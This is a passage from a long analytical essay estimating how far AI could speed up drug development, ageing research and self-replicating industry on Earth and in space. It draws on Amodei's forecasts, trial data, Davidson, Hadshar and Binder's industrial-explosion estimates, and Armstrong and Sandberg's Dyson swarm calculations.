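| 2 | Up to several hundred | Signs of benefit, side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Benefit over the alternative, safety at scale | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

At these rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The percentages are rough and undated, but other counts are also low. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* describes an analysis of 9,704 programmes in which vaccines had a 9.7 per cent chance of going from Phase 1 to approval.

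The three phases add up to less than seven years, but clinical development as a whole took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to the health-data company IQVIA (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Finding patients accounts for some of the difference. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) puts the median enrolment time at more than 16 months. Companies also pause between trials to analyse results, raise money and plan the next one, and the IQVIA Institute found that these pauses had grown by three months.

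### What instant discovery would save

Suppose that a share *s* of a programme's total time cannot be shortened, and that AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The programme as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/*s*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much adding processors will help.

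A 12-year programme might spend four years on discovery and laboratory work and eight on trials, pauses and review. If AI did the first four years' work instantly, *s*, the fraction of the original time remaining, would be 8/12 and the speed-up would be 1.5. A more intelligent AI would not raise that figure unless it also shortened the other eight years.

The table shows several ways to do that, with each row adding a change to those above it. It splits the eight years into one year for Phase 1, two for Phase 2, three for Phase 3 and two for pauses and review, which is an invented but plausible division.

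| Change | Years left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 1.5 |
| Pauses and review take six months instead of two years | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| One three-year trial replaces Phases 2 and 3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| An early marker of benefit shortens that trial to one year | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The pauses are the easiest to shorten because they depend on money, paperwork and rules. For example, regulators could review results as they arrive, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines. Merging two phases costs more because the company must pay for a large trial before it knows whether the drug seems to work, and two drugs in three fail that test.

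Early markers raise the speed-up most in this example, from 2.7 to 4.8, but they also carry the most risk. Doctors testing HIV drugs can measure the virus in a patient's blood within months instead of waiting for AIDS to develop, and this marker has proved reliable. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a misleading marker. They predict death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed them. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

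Better candidates also reduce the number of attempts, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a team starts each attempt only after the last one has failed, and that two in three drugs fail in Phase 2 and none fail at any other stage. The team will then have two failures, on average, before each success. If each failure takes four years of discovery and three of trials, and the success takes 12 years in total, the average wait for a working drug is 2 × 7 + 12 = 26 years. Instant discovery removes four years from each attempt and cuts the wait to 2 × 3 + 8 = 14 years. If the AI also doubles the pass rate to two in three, the average number of failures falls to 0.5 and the wait falls to 9.5 years. This is 2.7 times faster than the original 26 years, with no change to any trial.

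The team could instead test ten candidates at once. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of passing, at least one would pass 98 per cent of the time. But ten drugs aimed at the same wrong target would probably all fail, so parallel trials work best when the drugs are based on different ideas about the disease.

### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, contains the best-known forecast of faster medicine. Amodei expected AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagined it working as a biologist who designs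 experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, as well as analysing data.

Amodei names five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve. Processes in the outside world take time: cells take days to grow, and some studies of patients take decades. Data may be missing, and intelligence cannot always make up for that. Some systems are too complex or, like the weather, too chaotic to predict. Laws, ethics and other human constraints rule out many quick experiments. Physical laws cannot be broken. He expects intelligence to find ways round many of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

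His case for a tenfold acceleration rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are general tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Most of them do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

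This is a good argument that biology has room for more talent, though hindsight makes discoveries look easier than they were. Researchers spent much of those 25 years working out what CRISPR does in bacteria, helped by increasingly cheap gene sequencing. Amodei accepts that some delay of this kind is unavoidable. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments would have to work the first time.

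The forecast is weakest on drug trials. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with half the benefit needs four times as many patients. Drugs with large effects can also get faster approval. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 reached approval in nine months. One of them showed a clear effect in its main trial of about 43,000 volunteers, in which 162 people fell ill on placebo and eight on the vaccine.

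Amodei's forecast depends heavily on his expectation that delays will be about a year per drug. With one-year trials, researchers could run ten rounds in a decade, each building on the results of the last, but they could complete only one if drugs still took ten years from first trial to approval, as they did in 2025. The COVID-19 vaccines are encouraging evidence that trials can be quick, but conditions were unusually favourable because the virus was spreading so widely that a difference appeared within months. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease might work just as well, but trials could still take years to show it because the disease develops slowly.

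Amodei's later essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI. He repeats there that such AI could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer, a passage quoted by skybrian in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*. A 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, also covers whether regulation will destroy the technology's benefits.

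Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objects that he seems to assume AIs will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for the whole decade. Another suggests that nanotechnology, or simply humanlike robots, could speed up the experiments themselves. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will keep improving but that other factors will limit its effect. The commenters are right that nobody can rule out every way round a bottleneck. But robots that speed up lab work such as pipetting would not make a tumour grow faster, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that nanotechnology will arrive in time to help.

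### What drug researchers object to

Many drug researchers think AI has so far been applied to the wrong part of drug development. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, distinguishes finding a ligand, a molecule that binds to a target, from finding a drug, which also has to help patients without harming them. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the Perspective describes AI's clinical impact as "disappointingly limited". A Timmerman Report article by the same writers as the Perspective explains that AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein shapes, had unusually suitable data. The data are much worse for most of the problems that decide whether a drug works.

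A protein's shape can be measured fairly definitively, but a drug's effect on cells depends on the cell type, the dose, the laboratory method and the patient the cells came from, so two experiments can disagree without either being wrong. Datasets are also hard to combine. According to the summary of the article in This Week in Cheminformatics' *Thirty three*, four common collections of data on how the body handles drugs share only 0.1 per cent of their compounds. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that anyone can clean up such data well enough for AI to use.

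Investors disagree about what would help. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that more data on cells and populations, together with changes in regulation, would fundamentally disrupt the industry. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital replied that the biggest costs are in Phases 2 and 3, and feared that AI would speed up the statistics and paperwork but not running a trial at hundreds of sites.

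These objections are strong against the AI tools that companies have used so far. They are weaker against Amodei's forecast, because a system able to design and direct experiments could collect the missing data, though it would still have to wait for the results.

### Trial results in 2025 and 2026

Rentosertib is the best test of AI-led discovery because AI found both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, by blocking a protein called TNIK. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, went from looking for a target to naming a candidate in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This usually takes three to five years, so the company saved 1.5 to 3.5 years. If the trials take the usual ten years, total development time falls from 13–15 years to 11.5, making it 1.1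 to 1.3 times as fast.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the results of the first trial in patients. Researchers randomly assigned 71 people to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The researchers then measured how much air each patient could forcibly breathe out.

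| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | 95% range | Patients with serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml | 3 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml | 7 |

The gain in the 60 mg group is larger than the roughly 80 ml that doctors consider meaningful to patients. But combining the two ranges gives a difference of about 119 ml, give or take 130 ml, so chance could still explain it. Serious adverse events were also more common in the 60 mg group, though the drug may not have caused all of them. The results are promising for such a small trial, but they are far from proving that the drug works.

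A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026, with about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres taking rentosertib or placebo for a year. AIAIAI.FYI lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. The wait from the start of the trial to those results will be roughly twice as long as the search for the target and the molecule.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has much better evidence but is less clearly an AI drug. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics used physical simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Takeda, the Japanese company that now owns the drug, tested it in two Phase 3 trials with 692 and 1,108 participants (RTTNews, *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*). After 16 weeks, about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib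 had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30 per cent on an older pill and 12 per cent on placebo (PharmaShots, *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*, 2026).

Zasocitinib also outperformed deucravacitinib, a rival drug with the same target. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, reports completely clear skin in 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Psoriasis suits fast trials because skin visibly clears within weeks if a treatment works. Even so, the decision will come nearly seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020.

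Other candidates have failed. A drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics had identified with AI, got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies' drug programmes that used AI with similar ones that did not. The AI programmes had a 75 per cent success rate in Phase 1, well above the others, but did no better in Phase 2. Roland cautions that the sample is small. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, so AI seems to be designing safer molecules but not yet choosing better targets. At the FDA's success rates, even a perfect record in Phase 1 would multiply approvals by only 1.4, whereas a perfect record in Phase 2 would triple them.

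All these results also lag behind current AI. A drug now in Phase 3 comes from the methods of several years ago, and Phase 3 results for drugs designed with the AI of late 2026 may not arrive until the 2030s. The trials show that faster discovery has not yet brought medicines to patients sooner, but they are poor evidence about what the newest systems can do.

### Simulating cells and patients

A model that accurately predicted a drug's effects would be more useful than additional new molecules, because it could replace some experiments. Experts often guess wrong about whether a drug will succeed. Novartis expected its drug for a rare muscular dystrophy to earn $5 billion a year, and when it failed a late-stage trial in 2026, the company lost $30 billion in market value. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026) describes companies that simulate trials to try to spot such failures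 earlier.

Even single cells are still hard to model. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well seven deep-learning models, some trained on data from millions of cells, predicted changes in a cell's gene activity when researchers turned genes up or down. They compared the models with simple methods, which for pairs of genes meant adding together the effects of changing each gene alone. None of the models did better. Adding the effects ignores any interaction between the genes, so the models had not learned how genes interact, though later models may.

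Simulating a cell from physics is no easier. Researchers have simulated much of the chemistry of a bacterium stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a drug enters a body with hundreds of cell types that signal to one another and an immune system shaped by past infections. Much of this is unmeasured, so faster computers alone won't solve the problem.

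A model can be useful without being complete, though. AI weather models learned to forecast storms without tracking every eddy, and a drug model might predict liver damage without simulating the whole liver. But forecasters check their predictions against new weather every day, while drug developers learn only after months or years whether a patient benefited. An AI could collect results faster by running vast numbers of experiments on human cells or miniature organs grown in the laboratory. Researchers would still need more trials to check that these experiments predict what happens in people.

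### What long-lived animals prove

Treatments for ageing are the hardest medicines to develop quickly, because their effect on lifespan takes decades to observe. Amodei suggests that a compressed century could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but accepts that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children. Slowing ageing is a different task. The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122.

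Long-lived animals show that neither the laws of physics nor anything basic about mammalian cells limits a mammal to 120 years. Amodei points to turtles that live 200 years. Bowhead whales are a better example, since they are warm-blooded mammals and can also live past 200. Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but can live for more than 30 years, roughly ten times as long as mice do.

A whale has whale genes from conception, so its long life does not show that a treatment could slow ageing in a 60-year-old person, let alone reverse it. Drugs that extend the lives of laboratory animals are closer to what is needed, and Amodei cites some that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. But rats live only about three years, and a treatment that helps them may do less for humans, who already live much longer.

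### How long a trial of ageing would take

Trials that count deaths can finish in less than a lifetime. They produce results sooner when participants are older, because an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. The table gives rough estimates of how long a trial of 10,000 people, half of them on placebo, would need to run to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The estimates assume that 0.4 per cent of 50-year-olds die each year.

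| Effect of the treatment | Participants start at 50 | Participants start at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk of death by a fifth from the first day | 11 years | 3 years |
| Halves the rate at which the risk climbs with age | 10 years | 6 years |

If a treatment halved the pace of ageing, a trial in 70-year-olds could therefore show in about six years that it worked, which supports Amodei's point about large effects. A decade would allow one such trial and perhaps the start of another, but not the many rounds of improvement that a new kind of medicine usually needs. Nobody could tell by then whether the benefit lasted or whether harm appeared after 20 years.

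Amodei therefore thinks that the most important missing tool may be a reliable marker of ageing, one that people cannot improve without improving health. One candidate is the ageing clock, a formula that estimates a person's biological age from proteins or chemical marks on DNA in a blood sample. Researchers build a clock by finding the combination of measurements that best predicts people's age, or how soon they will die. If a drug slowed a reliable clock within months, its developers could try a new version every year.

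*AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that researchers applied six protein-based ageing clocks to the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, and that the drug appeared to lower patients' predicted biological age. But these patients had a serious lung disease, and a drug that reduces scarring and inflammation may change the proteins the clocks use without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body. Twelve weeks is also too short to know whether anyone will live longer.

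Ageing clocks can also give conflicting results. In a two-year trial called CALERIE, 220 healthy adults either cut their calories or ate normally. When Waziry and colleagues (2023) analysed the participants' DNA, one clock indicated that cutting calories had slowed ageing by 2 to 3 per cent, while two others showed no significant change. The trial was too short to show which clock was right.

As the irregular heartbeats show, a measurement can predict death very well in people who take no drug and still mislead once a drug changes it directly. To trust a clock, researchers need treatments that are known to lengthen or shorten life, and must check that the clock moves the right way for each of them. They can do some of this quickly by testing frozen blood from old trials whose participants they have followed for years, or by studying mice and dogs. An AI might find a better clock in those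 records than people have. But nobody has a treatment that greatly slows human ageing, so no old trial has tested one. The first such treatment will have to go through a slow trial that also tests the clock.

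## Factories that build more factories, on Earth and in space

A new factory can start making parts for the next factory as soon as it opens, but today it also needs workers, who take about twenty years to raise and train. If AI and robots did all the work, factories could multiply as fast as they could build one another. Such self-expanding industry is the main reason to believe the claim in Premise 4 that AI will soon supply the resources a technology needs.

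### What sets the doubling time

Suppose a group of machines can make every part of itself from raw materials. If copying itself takes a year, there will be two groups after one year, four after two and about a thousand after ten. The doubling time depends on how much the machines produce, how much material and energy a copy takes, and which part is slowest to make.

For example, suppose 1,000 tonnes of machines together make 10 tonnes of machinery a day. They need 100 days to make their own mass. If each kilogram takes 100 megajoules to make, the copy needs 10¹⁴ joules, which a 10-megawatt power supply delivers in 116 days. But if 10 tonnes of the machinery is computer chips and chip-making equipment, and the machines can make only 20 kilograms of this a day, the copy takes 500 days. The owners could shift more capacity to making this part, which would help until something else became the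 bottleneck.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) mentions a self-copying space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. The probe would have needed 500 years to make a copy, largely because it gathered fuel so slowly.

### Thirteen doublings, then thirty-one more

People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight strikes the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Energy use would have to double 13 times to match the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. The table shows when energy use would reach each level if steady doubling began in January 2027.

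| Doubling time | All the sunlight that strikes the Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| One month | February 2028 | September 2030 |
| One year | 2040 | 2071 |
| Ten years | 2157 | 2467 |

These dates come from simple arithmetic and are not forecasts, but they show how much depends on the doubling time. Going from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using the Sun's entire output, about two billion times as much, would take only 31 doublings.

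### Where waste heat stops growth on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap far more, about 2.7 watts per square metre. But waste heat from nuclear or fossil fuels grows with energy use, and the Earth has to warm up until it radiates the extra heat into space. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming Δ*T* from

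Δ*T*/*T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1,

where *T*₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin), *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3) and *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre).

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8 °C |
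| 8 | 10 | 3 °C |
| 9 | 20 | 6 °C |
| 10 | 41 | 12 °C |
| 13 | 330 | 70 °C |

The formula probably underestimates warming, because it ignores changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Balbi and Lingam applied it to industrial regions in 2100 and got 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

Six doublings would therefore add about as much heat as greenhouse gases do now, and nine would be disastrous. Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by 1 per cent a year. If energy use doubled every year, the same total increase would take about 14 years.

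Solar power does less harm because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Solar panels add heat mainly by being darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that perfectly efficient panels that reflect a tenth of the light would add 0.22 watts of heat for each watt they supply, which allows about two more doublings. Real panels are much less efficient, so they would allow fewer. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C.

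Engineers might also shade the Earth from space to make room for more waste heat. At its present temperature and with its present atmosphere, the planet can shed only about 240 watts per square metre. Even if they blocked all sunlight, waste heat would exceed that limit during the thirteenth doubling. Growth beyond a few thousandfold therefore has to happen away from Earth. Without shading, growth on nuclear power has to stop at a few hundredfold.

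### Estimates from today's factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, call rapid growth by self-copying machines an industrial explosion. In a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they expect it to come in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold, by bringing most workers and firms closer to the level of the best and by moving office staff into manual jobs. Robots then replace the workers, so factories can copy themselves. Finally, much smaller machines, perhaps including molecular assemblers, copy themselves even faster.

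Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot stage would begin with a doubling time of about a year, although at one point they say "a few years". One of their two methods compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. US manufacturing adds about $2.60 a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so it takes about two years to add as much value as these are worth. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. But the comparison leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, which would also have to double. Many of these need more equipment than factories do for each dollar of value they add.

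Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works day and night, as well as the best labourers, would do the work of six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, and so pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because building new factories quickly is expensive, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace costly human planning. They rightly give this method less weight, because so many robots would soon drive down the wages it relies on.

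For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled about every two years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, included the supply chain in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and on the equipment each one uses, to calculate which mix of industries would grow fastest if it reinvested all its output. That mix is machinery, metals, energy and construction, with almost no consumer goods. With robots in place of workers and no other new technology, this economy would double in size in about a year.

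Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026) allows for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays. With these included, the doubling time is about 14 months, or nine if the factories never stop. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy makes too few machines to grow that fast at first, so Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

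The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. All these estimates assume robots that can do every job in the mine, the steelworks and the factory, and no such robots exist today.

### Flies, rats and wet concrete

Factories should get faster at copying themselves with practice. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the time it takes the number of robots to double would halve after every one to five doublings. They use animals to judge how short this doubling time could become. In good conditions, two fruit flies can become 202 in eight days, and a population of rats can double in about six weeks.

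The flies show that something with a brain and muscles can copy itself quickly. But they eat sugars and proteins made by other organisms, whereas a robot economy has to start from rock. Some algae build themselves from little more than light, air, water and dissolved minerals and double within hours, but they do not build furnaces or turbines.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that robots would have time to become this fast before the Earth ran out of energy for them. They start with 100,000 humanoid robots and let them multiply a billionfold, to 100 trillion, which would use 5 per cent of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. If the gains from practice continued throughout that growth, the final doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one and less than a second on their most optimistic. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that nobody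 should extrapolate the trend that far.

The starting point matters too. The world has few robots but many mines, power stations and factories, which would have to multiply along with the robots. World energy use can grow only 500-fold before it reaches the same 5 per cent of sunlight. That is nine doublings, which leaves much less time for practice. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every third doubling, the whole expansion takes just over five years, and the doubling time falls to six or seven weeks by the end. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit their growth.

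Construction delays also count for more as growth speeds up. Suppose that each unit of equipment makes *a* units of new equipment a year, and that new equipment takes *τ* years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*gτ*).

If *a* is 0.8 and there is no delay, the economy doubles in about 10 months. With a six-month delay, it doubles in about 14 months. If the machines become ten times as productive with the same delay, the doubling time falls only to 3.5 months. If they become a hundred times as productive, it falls only to 1.5 months.

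Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. He was writing about AI that improves AI, but the generation time of factories is even harder to shorten, because concrete has to set and furnace linings have to cure. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

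Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* (2026) bases its estimate on the fastest demonstrated building times and on production redesigned for robots. The factories have no offices, and their machines are cheaper but wear out sooner. Some industries return to older methods, because a 1947 steelworks needed less machinery per tonne of steel, though many more workers. Under these assumptions, the doubling time falls to four to eight months. This is probably a better guide to what known technology could do than the example of the flies.

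### Copper, chips, customers and permission

The most familiar objection is that the economy would run out of some resource. Mined copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to dig ore with about 0.15 per cent copper, and would need more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne of metal. He replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow growth, and that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

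This argument is convincing for a tenfold expansion but not for a 500-fold one. When the concentration of copper in rock falls to around 0.1 per cent, the copper stops forming separate grains that miners can sort out, and the energy needed to extract it may rise a hundredfold or more. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, most of which is still in use. Five hundred times that is 400 billion tonnes. Estimates of the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 to 6 billion tonnes, so an economy 500 times larger would have to manage almost without copper.

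Oil would run short much sooner, after about two doublings. Solar panels with batteries, or nuclear plants, could replace it, though Binder expects that at present costs they would lengthen the doubling time towards two years.

Some readers of his series thought advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so builders could spend far more on making them, but he admitted that he had not investigated this in detail. The objection still stands, because spending more does not always make a long chain of specialised suppliers expand faster.

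There may also be jobs that robots cannot do. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

Another reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is a little over three doublings. After that, growth needs other sources of demand, such as data centres, armies or projects in space. Readers suggested arms races, which have no natural limit. Rivalry could probably keep growth going, but that growth is less certain than growth people want for its own sake.

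Governments might also refuse to permit the factories. Binder replies that an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, and that countries that banned it would fall behind the rest. This is a good reason to think a permanent ban by one country would not stop the growth, but a weaker reason to rule out delay, because disputes over land, pollution and power lines slow construction in nearly every country.

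A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder about the series commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair. Most of the replies to the objections work for the first three or four doublings and get much weaker after that. If robots could do all the work and people allowed it, a tenfold expansion within a decade would be plausible. A 500-fold expansion would need new materials, new customers and a way to deal with the heat.

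Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes an indicator that traces spending on a product through its whole supply chain and measures the share that pays for equipment and other capital instead of labour. If this share came close to 100 per cent for the industries that make machines, those machines would nearly be copying themselves.

### Taking Mercury apart

Industry in space could use far more sunlight without heating the Earth. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how quickly a civilisation could capture the Sun's whole output and use it to send machines to other galaxies. They wanted to show how puzzling it is that we see no sign of aliens.

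They proposed a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, with Mercury as the raw material. Their method is exploratory engineering with two broad assumptions added: that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can do. The calculation itself rests on five more:

- The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
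- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch comes back to Mercury as useful power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions, the builders take Mercury apart in 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

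The equation for construction delays shows that the five-year delay limits growth more than the energy supply does. A square kilometre of collector near Mercury's orbit receives 9 gigawatts of sunlight, of which 300 megawatts goes into lifting material off Mercury. That lifts 33 kilograms a second, enough for about 135 square kilometres of new collectors a year. The table gives 36 years instead of 31 because it treats Mercury's gravity as constant.

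| Change to the assumptions | Doubling time | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 36 |
| One square metre of panels at the start | 8 months | 50 |
| A tenth as much power for lifting | 13 months | 59 |
| A delay of 50 years instead of five | 5 years | 243 |

Starting with a millionth of the panels adds only 14 years. A tenfold loss of power also has a fairly small effect, but a tenfold increase in the delay makes the project take nearly seven times as long. Full automation matters more than any of these changes, because growth can be exponential only if machines can build the collectors by themselves.

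Heat looks like a much larger obstacle to taking Mercury apart than Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, though they do mention the cooling of its core as a worry. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the builders did all the processing in space, lost only 1 per cent of the lifting energy as heat on the ground, and finished in four years, the surface would reach about 2,400 kelvin, hot enough to melt iron. To keep it at 1,000 kelvin, they would have to spread the work over more than 130 years. Enormous radiators might help, but the builders would have to make those too.

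The finished swarm would also need constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates that a complete swarm on random orbits would destroy itself within about a year, because each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. Carefully arranged orbits prevent this at first, but the pull of planets and the pressure of sunlight gradually shift them. Most swarms would therefore be short-lived by astronomical standards once their owners stopped steering them. Armstrong and Sandberg had considered steering a minor problem because the collectors have plenty of power, and Lacki's result does not contradict that.

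### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg would then use the swarm's power to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and eventually sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy. The probe needs a rocket only to slow down. The last two columns show how long the launches would use the swarm's entire output.

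| Rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | With a 30-gram replicator | With a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title depend on the 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg justify it by pointing to acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. But an acorn has soil, water and air to grow in, and does not have to mine an asteroid or launch a rocket. With the 500-tonne replicator from Freitas's design, the launches would take thousands of years, which is still short compared with journeys of millions or billions of years.

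Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rockets and dust as the weakest. A rocket's mass rises exponentially with the speed it has to lose. If a fission rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, the probe's mass would grow from 31 tonnes to about 9,600. A single grain of dust could destroy one of the fastest probes, so the researchers allow 40 of these probes per galaxy so that at least one arrives. If there were ten times as much dust, their formula would require about 700 trillion probes for each of the most distant galaxies.

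### The limit set by light

A civilisation that already uses the whole output of its star can keep growing only by reaching other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so after *t* years its ships can be no more than *t* light years from home, and the space within reach is at most (4/3)π*t*³ cubic light years. If stars are spread evenly, its resources can grow no faster than the cube of time.

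The speed of light would soon limit exponential growth. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in the visible universe at about 5 × 10²². A civilisation that started with one star and doubled the number it used every year would need all of them after about 75 years. In that time, light from the Sun reaches only about 7,000 stars.

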